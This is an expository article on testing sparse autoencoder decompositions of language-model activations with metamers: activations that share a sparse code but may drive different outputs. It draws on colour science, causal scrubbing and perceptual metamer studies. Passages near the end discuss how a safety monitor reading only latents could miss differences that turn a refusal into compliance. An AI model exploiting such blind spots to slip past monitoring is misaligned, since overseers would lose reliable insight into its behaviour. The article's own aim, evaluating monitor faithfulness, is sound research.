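# Testing interpretability decompositions with metamers: inputs and activations that match the description but differ elsewhere

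## Colour matches, network activations and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One common approach rewrites the network's internal state, a long vector of numbers, as a short list of parts that a person can name. A rule for doing this is called a decomposition, and the best-known kind for language models is the sparse autoencoder. A decomposition can leave out something the network uses. Researchers can look for such an omission by building two different internal states that the decomposition describes identically, then comparing what the network does from each. These states are called metamers, a term from colour science for physically different lights that look the same.

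Colour matching goes back to the nineteenth century, and researchers have since synthesised metamers for deep networks. Nobody appears to have published work on metamers of a language model's sparse code under that name, so much of the evidence about sparse autoencoders comes from similar tests.

### Lights that match

Measuring a light's power every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, roughly the visible range, gives a list of 31 numbers. *Colorimetry*, a handbook chapter on colour measurement by Brainard and Stockman, uses this representation and contrasts it with how little of that information the eye retains. Daylight colour vision depends on three classes of cone cell, most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. A photon's wavelength affects the chance that a cone absorbs it, but every absorbed photon has the same effect on the cone. A single cone can therefore respond identically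 to a dim light at a wavelength it absorbs well and a brighter light at a wavelength it absorbs poorly.

So each cone class boils 31 numbers down to one: multiply the power at each wavelength by the cone's sensitivity there, then add everything up. Write the light as a column vector s with N entries, and stack the three sensitivity curves as the rows of a matrix C, which makes C a 3-by-N matrix. The three cone responses are the vector Cs. Two lights s and s′ match when

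Cs = Cs′

or, equivalently, when C(s − s′) = 0. For N = 31 this is three equations in 31 unknowns. The three sensitivity curves are linearly independent, meaning that no one of them is a weighted sum of the other two, so the equations remove exactly three degrees of freedom. That leaves 31 − 3 = 28 independent directions in which the spectrum can change while all three cone responses stay put.

A smaller case can be checked by hand. Suppose there were only four wavelengths, and three cones with sensitivities (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The lights (2, 2, 2, 2) and (3, 1, 3, 1) both produce the responses (4, 4, 4). Their difference, (1, −1, 1, −1), produces (0, 0, 0), and only its multiples do the same. The colour scientist Günter Wyszecki named such differences metameric blacks, because they produce the same cone responses as no light at all. Brainard and Stockman describe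 making metamers by finding a basis for the null space of the matrix (the set of all vectors it sends to zero), then adding random combinations of the basis vectors to the light, one for each metamer needed. No wavelength can carry negative power, so here one can add at most two units of the black to (2, 2, 2, 2).

Screens depend on such matches. The University of Pennsylvania's *color vision*, a set of course notes, compares the spectrum of a tungsten bulb with that of a television monitor adjusted to match it. The two spectra are very different, but the lights look the same. The notes also explain why the match holds even though cells respond nonlinearly, as when a cone's electrical response saturates in strong light. If two lights lead to the same photon absorptions, then anything the cell or the brain computes from those absorptions will also be the same, however complicated the computation.

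Whether two lights match depends on the observer. If we replace C with the sensitivities of a camera's sensors, the same algebra gives the camera's metamers, which may differ from the eye's. Brainard and Stockman state that unless the eye's sensitivity curves are weighted sums of the camera's, some pair of lights will give identical readings in the camera and different responses in the eye. The image file then records the same colour for both lights, although a person beside the camera would have seen them as different.

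### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes sums of the numbers it receives, weighted by learned weights, and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Here, "activation" means the whole vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute an activation at every layer for every token.

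Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer organises its layers around a running vector, the residual stream. The model starts each token off with a vector x. A component computes some function h of the current vector (and, in the case of attention components, of the vectors at earlier tokens) and adds the result back:

new x = x + h(x)

The next component does the same to the new x. McCormick (2025) compares this to an assembly line that runs straight from input to output, with each component taking something from the line and putting something back. A final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which are then converted into probabilities for the next token. A researcher can also stop at some layer, replace the activation with a different vector, and let the remaining layers run. Most experiments relevant to metamers of a sparse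 code use this method.

Since components only add to the stream, what an early layer writes can still be there many layers later. *Talking Heads* finds that components in two language models write into a handful of directions in the stream, from which later layers read. One such channel in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has three dimensions, while the whole vector has hundreds. A channel that narrow may account for very little of the vector's length, so a decomposition could reconstruct most of the vector accurately and still miss the channel.

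Researchers decompose activations mostly because individual coordinates rarely have a clear meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that this happens because networks represent features (the variables they use) as directions in activation space, and represent more features than the space has dimensions. A high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions, and if only a few features are active at a time, the interference between them stays tolerable. In their small trained networks, five features formed the corners of a pentagon in a two-dimensional space once each feature was absent 90% of the time.

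*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to illustrate a kind of metamerism that superposition produces. Red, green and blue are represented by three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with red, green and blue amounts (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the point (1/3, 0). So does a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel. If colours are assumed to be sparse, using at most two of the three arrows, the point can only be read as dark red, but salmon can no longer be represented. The ambiguity in this example is that two feature lists share one vector, which is the reverse of the metamer test, where two vectors share one feature list.

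### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the model under study. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer vector z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

z = σ(Wx + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

W and D are learned matrices, a and b are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Its value is the latent's strength, and the matching column of D is the latent's direction. The vector z is the sparse code. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the few active latents, plus the offset.

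Training adjusts W, D, a and b to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The penalty S(z) grows with the number or strength of the active latents, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and fewer active latents. This standard objective does not depend on what the model does with x afterwards.

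In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and its reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of its latents were dead, meaning that they never became active over ten million tokens. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call latents "features". Keeping the two words apart matters for the metamer test, because it is uncertain whether a latent corresponds to a variable the model uses.

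SAEs differ mainly in σ. Three versions are common:

- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its usual penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of the latent strengths, which has the side effect of shrinking them.
- TopK keeps the k largest numbers and zeroes the rest. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied it to language models up to GPT-4; it needs no penalty, since k fixes the length of the list.
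- JumpReLU zeroes any number below a learned threshold, one per latent, and leaves larger numbers as they are. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it with a penalty on the number of active latents.

If four latents have values of 3.0, 1.5, 0.4 and −1.2 before σ, ReLU gives 3.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 0. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 3.0. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 gives 3.0, 1.5, 0 and 0. In practice, more latents are active, but still few relative to the size of the dictionary. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses public TopK SAEs with k = 50 for Llama and Qwen models, and JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 50 active latents for a Gemma model.

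Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that each choice of σ builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the others; TopK suits concepts that point in different directions and all take up the same number of dimensions. When the data violated an SAE's assumption, the SAE missed concepts. So two SAEs trained on the same layer can describe the same activation differently, and two activations that are metamers for one SAE need not be metamers for the other, much as two colours that match for the eye may not match for a camera.

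Whatever the SAE, one identity always holds:

activation = reconstruction + error, or x = x̂ + e

The equation x = x̂ + e holds by definition, because e is x − x̂. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this when it inserts SAEs into a running model. It computes e on the original input and holds it fixed, so the model gives the same outputs as before. On that paper's task prompts, e accounted for 6% of the variance at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call this unexplained part "dark matter" in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

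### Measuring what a reconstruction loses

Variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A score of 0% means the SAE does no better than always guessing x̄, and 100% means perfect reconstruction. The score is usually reported with L0, the average number of latents active at once. For a given training method and dictionary size, a lower L0 normally means less accurate reconstruction.

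Neither number involves the model's behaviour. To measure that, researchers put x̂ in place of x, let the later layers run and look at the predictions. The next-token loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports the rise in this loss for SAEs at several sparsity levels. These are its JumpReLU figures in one setting:

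| L0 | Squared error | Rise in next-token loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3.34 | 0.579 | 92.2% |
| 38 | 2.62 | 0.365 | 95.1% |
| 75 | 1.98 | 0.221 | 97.0% |
| 155 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 98.4% |
| 626 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 99.9% |

With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.579 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell to about 56% of its original value. At 155 active latents, it fell to about 89%. These drops are noticeable, and the last column makes them look smaller than they are. "Loss recovered" usually compares the rise in loss with the rise caused by replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Their own SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on this measure, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was only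 as good as that of a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

The loss also has a blind spot: it depends only on the probability of the one token that came next. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the full set of probabilities. If P is the original model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after some change to the activation, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln [P(t)/Q(t)]

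with the sum running over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters in general, so P and Q are not interchangeable.

Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, "located" 0.2 and "a" 0.1, and that altering an activation changes these to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. If the text continues with "Paris", the loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 in both cases. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.7 ln 1 + 0.2 ln 2 + 0.1 ln ½ ≈ 0.069, which is a small change that a metamer test has to be able to detect.

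Replacing x with x̂ tests only one of infinitely many possible changes to the activation, the removal of e. For the cones, a null-space calculation finds every change that leaves the three responses the same, and these changes form a 28-dimensional space. An SAE, however, has a nonlinear encoder, and the relevant observer is the rest of the network. The questions are then what can change in an activation while its sparse code stays the same, and whether the network's predictions change as well.

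## What a matched pair can and cannot prove

If two activations have the same sparse code but lead to different predictions, the code omits something in the activations that affects the prediction. The same argument applies to any decomposition.

### The argument

Let x be an activation, D(x) the description that a decomposition assigns to it, and F(x) the output that the rest of the network computes from it. In a transformer, later layers also read the activations at other tokens. The researcher holds those fixed, so that F depends on x alone. D is sufficient if there is some function g, however complicated, such that

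F(x) = g(D(x)) for every x

Anyone who knew g could then work out the network's output from the description, without seeing the activation. A matched pair can rule this out:

1. The two activations have the same description: D(x) = D(x′).
2. The network's outputs from them differ: F(x) ≠ F(x′).
3. If D were sufficient, then F(x) = g(D(x)) = g(D(x′)) = F(x′), which contradicts line 2.
4. So D is not sufficient.

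Conversely, if activations with the same description always lead to the same output, we can define g(d) as the output from any activation whose description is d. A description is therefore sufficient exactly when no mismatched pairs exist.

The three cone responses are sufficient for daylight colour vision because the brain has no other source of information about colour. In a language model, by contrast, the later layers receive the activation x itself, including whatever the SAE discards. Only an experiment can show whether the discarded part affects what those layers compute.

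Suppose D describes a sentence only by its word counts, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same description. A model reads each sentence and answers the question "Who did the biting?" with "the dog" for the first and "the man" for the second. A rule that uses only word counts would give the same answer for both. Since the sentences differ only in word order, the model must use word order. Here D describes the input rather than an activation, but the argument is the same.

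The pair does not show how the model uses word order. The model might work out the subject of the verb, or it might just name the first noun. A sentence like "the man the dog bit ran away" would distinguish the two.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: decomposing it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. When validation fails, either the decomposition or the descriptions need improving. If two activations have the same SAE code but differ elsewhere, the fault lies with the decomposition, because we can find such a pair without describing what any of the SAE's latents do.

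### One mismatch against many agreements

Sufficiency is a claim about every pair with the same description, so one clear mismatch refutes it, but the next pair could still differ however many have agreed. Suppose a model that rates restaurant reviews as positive or negative is again described by word counts. It gives "great service, lovely food" and "lovely food, great service" the same rating, and the same is true of most reviews when their phrases are rearranged. A researcher could collect hundreds of such pairs before trying "the food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good", which have the same word counts but opposite meanings.

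Pairs that agree still count as evidence. If 300 randomly drawn matched pairs all agree, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such pairs mismatch, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. This bound covers only pairs drawn in the same way, so a search that aims for mismatches might still find one in minutes.

Synthesised metamers also usually match only approximately. An optimiser brings D(x′) very close to D(x), but the small remaining difference might be what changed the output, so a mismatch is clear only if that difference is too small to explain it. For metamers of vision and hearing models, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) required the activations to match far better than those of randomly chosen pairs of natural stimuli, on three measures of similarity.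 With an SAE, one could also change the active latents by the remaining difference alone and see whether the output changes as much.

Finally, "for every x" could mean every vector of the right length or only the activations that real text produces, so the range has to be stated. A pair of artificial activations refutes sufficiency over the wider range, but researchers disagree about how much that matters for a model that only processes text.

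### A graded version

Taken literally, the criterion rules out almost every decomposition that discards anything. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, D keeps only the first, and F(x) = x₁ + 0.001x₂. The activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) have the same description but give outputs of 1 and 1.001, so D is not sufficient, even though the number it discards barely affects the output. An exactly sufficient decomposition can ignore only differences that do not change the network's output. Some such differences exist. For example, a ReLU maps both −1 and −2 to 0. But standard SAE training does not restrict the discarded part to these differences.

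An SAE with no reconstruction error would be sufficient, because its code would determine x and therefore F(x). *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in practice the error is never zero, and classes SAEs as approximate translations of the underlying model.

A more useful quantity is the size of the failure. One can compare how much the output varies within a matched set with how much it varies between unrelated inputs:

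R = (average distance between outputs of matched pairs) / (average distance between outputs of unrelated pairs)

If R is 0, the description determined the output on every pair sampled. If R is 1, two activations with the same description produce outputs that differ as much as those of two arbitrary activations. The distance between outputs can be the KL divergence, or the squared difference if the output is a number.

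With squared differences and random sampling, R has a second interpretation. Suppose four equally common activations lead to outputs of 1, 3, 7 and 9. The activations behind 1 and 3 have description A, and those behind 7 and 9 have description B. Draw two activations with the same description, allowing the same one twice. Half the time the squared difference is 0 and half the time it is 4, so the average is 2. Drawing both from the full set of four gives an average of 20, and R = 2/20 = 0.1. Now try to predict the output from the description. The best guesses are 2 for A and 8 for B, with a mean squared error of 1, while the outputs have a variance of 10. The ratio is 0.1 again. In general,

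R = E[Var(F | D)] / Var(F)

which is the share of the output's variance that no function of the description can predict.

Earlier research on explaining networks through human concepts estimated something similar by learning g. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) motivates such a measure by noting that TCAV, a popular concept score, can show that a concept is related to a prediction, but may find several mildly related concepts and miss the main one. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) computes a completeness score by training a small network, with 500 hidden units, to recover a model's predictions from its concept scores alone. The more accurate the small network, the closer the concepts are to being sufficient. A low score is ambiguous, though, because the small network may have trained badly.

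For a yes-or-no concept c and a yes-or-no prediction h, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that no training is necessary. With yes as +1 and no as −1, the main term of the completeness score is

½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c = ℓ]| · Pr(c = ℓ)

summed over ℓ = +1 and ℓ = −1. Suppose half the inputs contain the concept, and the model answers yes to 90% of those and to 30% of the rest. The average predictions are 0.8 and −0.4, so the score is ½ + ½(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.8. This is the accuracy of guessing yes whenever the concept is present and no otherwise, which is right 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. All one needs is the model's average answer within each set of matching inputs.

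A description can score badly even when its parts are relevant. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when a picture contains a cat or a dog but not both, and "no" otherwise. Cats and dogs each appear in half the pictures, independently of each other. Knowing only whether there is a cat, or only whether there is a dog, leaves the answer as uncertain as before, so R = 1. Knowing both determines the answer, so R = 0.

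R can also make a description look better than it is. Unrelated inputs lead to very different outputs, so a change that matters in practice may look tiny by comparison, much as comparing against a zeroed residual stream makes a poor reconstruction look good. Averaging also hides rare failures. If one matched pair in ten thousand makes a model switch from refusing a dangerous request to complying, R will hardly change. Geiger and colleagues leave the distance, the sampling and the summary statistic open for this kind of reason, suggesting that safety might require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some inputs and a looser one elsewhere. It makes sense to report the raw output change and the largest mismatch found along with R.

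### What "uses" means

When researchers write that a network uses some information, they may mean only that its activations contain it. They often establish this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, so a probe might recover a sentence's word order almost perfectly even if later layers ignore it.

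"Uses" can also mean that the information affects the output, so that F changes when the information changes and everything in the description stays the same. A mismatched pair proves use in this sense.

Or it can mean that the information affects the particular behaviour under study. Word order changes the answer to "Who did the biting?" but should make no difference to "Does the sentence mention an animal?". To test a claim about one behaviour, a researcher has to compare that behaviour rather than the whole output. If a matched pair produced the two sets of probabilities in the "Paris" example, the description would not be enough to determine the model's full set of predictions, but it might still be enough to determine whether the model gets the capital right.

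Feather and colleagues asked human participants to name the object or word in each metamer. The classical metamer test instead checks whether people can tell two stimuli apart, which they can do using any difference they notice. The study used the naming task because most of its models had learned only one task, such as recognising objects. A model could therefore pass if people still recognised its metamers, even if they looked or sounded odd.

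### Which system is under test

In the camera and eye example, the camera's readings are the description and the eye is the system under test. When both systems are linear, the description is sufficient exactly when the eye's sensitivity curves are weighted sums of the camera's, which is the condition Brainard and Stockman give. In perception research with deep networks, the model supplies the description and a person is the system under test. When an SAE supplies the description, the system under test is a network.

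| Setting | What stays the same | System under test | What a mismatch reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and eye | Camera readings | The eye | The eye separates lights that the camera confuses |
| Model metamers | Activations at one stage of a model | A person | The person relies on something the model discards |
| Sparse autoencoder | Sparse code | The later layers of the network | The network relies on something the code omits |

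Feather and colleagues treat recognisable metamers as a necessary condition for a model to replicate human invariances, but a model whose metamers are all recognisable to people may still lack some invariances that people have. Similarly, a decomposition may pass the test while keeping far more information than the network needs. A decomposition that copied the activation unchanged would never produce a mismatch, but it would explain nothing. Matching outputs also don't establish that the network computes them in the way a researcher thinks it does.

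### Ablation and adversarial examples

In an ablation, a researcher removes or overwrites part of a network and measures the effect. Ablating an SAE latent changes the sparse code, so it tests whether something in the description matters. Metamers share the same code, so comparing them tests whether something outside the description matters.

Ablation results depend heavily on what replaces the missing part. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives the example of a component that has the same nonzero output throughout a task. Setting that output to zero may ruin the model's performance, but substituting the component's output from another input changes nothing. *Causal Scrubbing* (Redwood Research, 2022) argues for substitution. If a model literally didn't use an activation, replacing it with huge numbers would do no harm, but hardly any part of a real network would pass that test.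 Researchers usually care about whether the activation has information relevant to the task. Substituting the activation from a random input tests this, because it keeps the values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input.

Replacing x with its reconstruction x̂ ablates the reconstruction error. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the model that runs on x̂ the "proxy". If the proxy and the original always agree, the code is sufficient, because the proxy's output depends on the code alone. If they disagree, the code may still be sufficient. For example, if an SAE's reconstruction is always exactly half the activation, its code contains everything about x, yet the proxy could behave quite differently from the original. Also, x and x̂ need not be metamers, since encoding x̂ can give a different code from encoding x. Experiments that swap in the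 reconstruction are therefore similar to the metamer test but not equivalent to it, and applying their results to metamers requires some care.

An adversarial example is an input with a change that is too small for people to notice but alters a model's decision. In the argument above, human perception corresponds to D and the model to F. Unlike adversarial examples, two metamers can differ by any amount as long as the description stays the same. Model metamers also reverse the roles, because the model's activations match while the person's judgement may change.

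### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is the established method closest to metamer testing. Its hypotheses match parts of a network to steps of a calculation that a person can follow. Suppose the input is three numbers and, according to the hypothesis, part A of the network computes only whether the first number is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) are then equivalent for A, so A's activations on them should be interchangeable.

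The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows. It works backwards through the network from the output. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random dataset input that agrees with the original on the relevant step. Parts that should not matter get their activations from any random input. The researcher then measures how well the network still performs.

Redwood Research applied this method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The most detailed hypothesis kept 72% of the performance, on a scale where 100% is the model's normal loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. For induction, in which a model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, a simple hypothesis about a two-layer model kept only 35%. Letting information flow through more paths raised this to 86%. So the method can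 show that an explanation is incomplete and guide repairs.

Causal scrubbing can only use swaps that the dataset contains, and the two inputs must agree exactly on the features the hypothesis describes. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at three positions and a certain last name at three others, where probably only one such text exists on the web. Sparse codes have the same problem, because they have dozens of active latents, each with a real-valued strength, and two different passages will almost never produce exactly the same code. Redwood Research notes that the problem goes away if one can make matching samples some other way, which is what synthesising metamers does. Synthesis could also separate two features that always occur together in the data, which causal scrubbing cannot do.

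Causal scrubbing normally compares average performance, so if the swaps fix ten of the model's mistakes and cause ten new ones, the average may not change. Comparing the outputs of each matched pair would reveal all twenty changes.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention also transplants part of an activation from one input (the source) to another (the base), but it can test predicted changes as well as predicted sameness. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of shapes. The correct answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The researcher hypothesizes that certain neurons in a network hold the result for the left-hand pair.

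In the base input triangle, triangle; triangle, square, the left pair is equal and the right pair is unequal, so the answer is "false". Suppose we replace the neurons' values in the base run with their values from a source whose left pair is unequal. Under the algorithm, both pairs now count as unequal, so the answer should switch to "true". If the network's answer also switches, the hypothesis passes one test. If the source's left pair is square, square instead, the answer should stay "false". This second swap uses a matched pair, because two triangles and two squares have the same description, "equal".

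Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. *PLOT* (2026), which develops a way of locating an algorithm's variables inside a network, includes the usual caveat that high accuracy supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs evaluated but does not establish that it is exact. Interchange interventions need a hypothesis about the whole calculation that is detailed enough to predict the answer after a swap. A metamer test of an SAE needs no algorithm and no names for the latents, since the only prediction is that the output will not change, but it does not show what the latents do when they change.

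### Decompositions that declare their error

Many researchers who use SAEs would object that they never claimed the sparse code was sufficient. They write x = x̂ + e and keep the error e in the analysis. The software package *circuit-tracer*, for instance, uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate what a component computes. Its graphs of how a model's internal parts influence each other and the output include separate nodes for the error. On this view, a mismatched pair only confirms that the code is incomplete, which the error nodes already acknowledge.

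As the objection says, the code and the error together are sufficient, but this is true of any SAE, however bad, because x can be reconstructed exactly from them. The error has as many dimensions as the original activation, and nobody has interpreted it. People read and reason about the list of latents, and an explanation of a behaviour in terms of latents depends on that list being close to sufficient for the behaviour.

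Declaring the error does change how to read the result. If two activations have the same code, they have the same reconstruction, so

x − x′ = e − e′

and the entire difference between them lies in the error. The output change then measures how much the network depends on the error while the code stays fixed. An analysis of latents alone would miss it completely. In the attribution method of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, only latents that differ between two inputs can receive a nonzero score, and at the layer where two activations are metamers, none do. A graph with error nodes can at least show that something unexplained affected the output.

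Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, wrote in a later review of *Causal Scrubbing* that very faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models are probably infeasible, and that researchers should judge methods by their performance on practical tasks. Matched pairs are relevant even by that standard. Suppose a safety monitor reads only an SAE's code and raises an alarm when certain latents are active. If two activations have the same code, but the model refuses a dangerous request when run from one and complies when run from the other, the monitor must produce the same result for both.

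## Metamers in studies of human perception and brain responses

For colour, the eye keeps only the three cone responses. Deeper in the brain, nobody knows in advance which quantities are preserved, so researchers guess a set of measurements. They then synthesise an image or sound that matches a real one on all of them, and test whether people can tell the two apart or whether a brain region responds to them differently. An SAE's code is a similar guess about what a network uses, and perception researchers have already met several of the problems that testing it would involve.

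### Textures with the same statistics

Two patches of gravel look like the same material even though their individual stones don't match, so the visual system must recognise gravel by something other than the exact positions of the stones. Starting in 1962, the vision scientist Béla Julesz explored the idea that it uses statistics, such as how often a point is dark, or how often two points a certain distance apart are both dark. If so, two textures with the same statistics should look alike at a glance.

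Two textures can match on every statistic that involves one or two points and still look different. A simple example uses strips of three cells, with 1 for black and 0 for white. One texture contains only the strips 000, 011, 101 and 110, equally often. Another contains only 111, 100, 010 and 001, also equally often. In both, each cell is black half the time, and any two cells are both black a quarter of the time. The textures therefore match on every statistic that involves one or two cells, but the number of black cells in a strip is always even in the first and always odd in the second. Julesz and his colleagues eventually built full-size textures on a similar principle, and people could tell some of them apart at a glance.

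In 2000 Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published a richer list. Their method passes an image through filters that respond to edges and stripes of different orientations and sizes, much as neurons do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. It then multiplies pairs of filter responses and averages the products over the image. In a picture of a brick wall, for example, the mortar lines produce strong responses from the horizontal filters at regular intervals, so the product of two responses one brick-height apart is large on average.

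To synthesise a texture, the method starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until all the averages match those of the photograph. Starting from different noise gives a different image with the same statistics. For many materials, the result looks like another patch of the same material. This doesn't work for a photograph of a street, because averages over the whole image don't record where the windows and the pavement are.

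### Peripheral vision

Jeremy Freeman and Simoncelli adapted the method to whole scenes in 2011 by averaging within many small, overlapping regions. They took the layout of the regions from the brain. Each neuron in the visual cortex responds to a limited patch of the visual field, its receptive field. Receptive fields grow roughly in proportion to their distance from the point where a person is looking, a distance that vision scientists call eccentricity and measure in degrees. They also grow from one visual area to the next: at the same eccentricity, those in V2, the second area, are about twice as wide as those in V1. In the model,

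region diameter = s × eccentricity

where s is the scaling. With s = 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is 5 degrees across. The model keeps the averages for each region and discards the arrangement of things inside it, so a larger s discards more.

Testing whether a person can tell a synthesised image from the original can reveal the size of the regions over which their visual system averages. Suppose the original is a row of four brightness values, 1, 3, 5, 7, and the synthesised version is 7, 5, 3, 1. Both average 4. If the person's visual system averages over all four values, the two rows are metamers. If it averages over pairs, the first row gives 2 and 6 and the second gives 6 and 2, so the person can tell them apart.

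People should therefore perform at chance until s exceeds the scaling of their own visual system, and better after that. Freeman and Simoncelli derived a curve for this, which Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, write as

d′ = α(1 − s_c²/s²) if s > s_c, and 0 otherwise

Here d′ is a standard measure of how well someone discriminates two stimuli, α is the highest value it can reach, and s_c is the critical scaling. If s_c is 0.5, then d′ is 0 at s = 0.5, about 0.56α at s = 0.75 and 0.75α at s = 1. Looking longer might raise α but shouldn't change s_c, because it can't recover information that an earlier stage has lost.

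Four observers each saw two synthesised images for a fifth of a second each, then a repeat of one of them, and had to say which one was repeated. The critical scaling averaged 0.48. Freeman and Simoncelli compared this with ten sets of recordings from monkeys and other primates, where receptive field scaling was about 0.21 in V1, 0.46 in V2 and 0.84 in V4, a later area. They concluded that the loss happens in V2. A simpler model, which kept only the strength of the filter responses, gave a critical scaling of 0.26, close to the value for V1. Doubling the viewing time made observers more accurate but did not measurably change the critical scaling, and neither did an arrow directing their attention to the part of the image with the largest difference.

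Freeman and Simoncelli did not claim that individual V2 neurons compute these particular averages. Colour matches have the same limitation. They determine which combinations of wavelengths the cones distinguish as a group, but many different sets of three sensitivity curves would produce the same matches. Likewise, if two SAEs' codes can always be converted into each other, the SAEs have exactly the same metamers, even if only one has interpretable latents.

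### Comparing with the original

Freeman and Simoncelli's observers compared synthesised images only with each other, never with the original photographs. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, argue that two synthesised images can be hard to tell apart for trivial reasons. For example, two samples of white noise (random, unrelated pixel values) could have the same average brightness and contrast as a photograph of a street. People would struggle to tell the samples apart but could easily tell either one from the photograph. A researcher who compared only the noise samples might conclude that human vision keeps only average brightness and contrast.

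In the notation for matched pairs, let x be the photograph and x′ and x″ be two images synthesised to match it, so that D(x) = D(x′) = D(x″). Even if F(x′) = F(x″), F(x) could be different. Both synthesised images started as noise, and the procedure added only the structure that D describes, so they may look alike because they both lack the same structure from the photograph.

An earlier abstract, *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited*, proposed matching a real scene as the strong test. It also objected that Freeman and Simoncelli's task relied heavily on memory, because observers had to remember two images until the third appeared.

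Wallis and colleagues ran both comparisons with eight observers and 20 photographs. Ten photographs were mostly texture, such as grass, gravel or fur. The other ten had more faces, buildings, text and long edges. In each trial, observers saw three images in a row, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. These are the estimated critical scalings, with 95% credible intervals:

| Images compared | Scene-like photographs | Texture-like photographs |
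|---|---|---|
| Two synthesised images | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.50) |
| Original and synthesised image | 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) | 0.36 (0.29 to 0.43) |

At a scaling of 0.5, every observer distinguished the originals from the synthesised images well above chance. The scene-like photographs matter most because, if the visual system averages over regions of a fixed size whatever the image, the photograph that needs the smallest regions sets the maximum region size for all of them. Two photographs were still easy to distinguish from their synthesised versions at 0.25, the smallest scaling at which the software worked reliably. Computing one image at that scaling took about 35 hours.

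Wallis and colleagues conclude that the regions would have to be as small as V1 receptive fields, or perhaps smaller. Synthesised images would then be so close to the originals that the model would explain little about how vision compresses a scene.

They also ruled out poor matching as the cause. The software matched scene-like photographs less closely than texture-like ones, with an average error of 0.11 against 0.01, so observers might have noticed errors left by the optimiser rather than a gap in the model. When they left out the four worst-matched photographs, the average errors were level, and the critical scalings for the comparison with originals were 0.24 and 0.36, almost the same as before.

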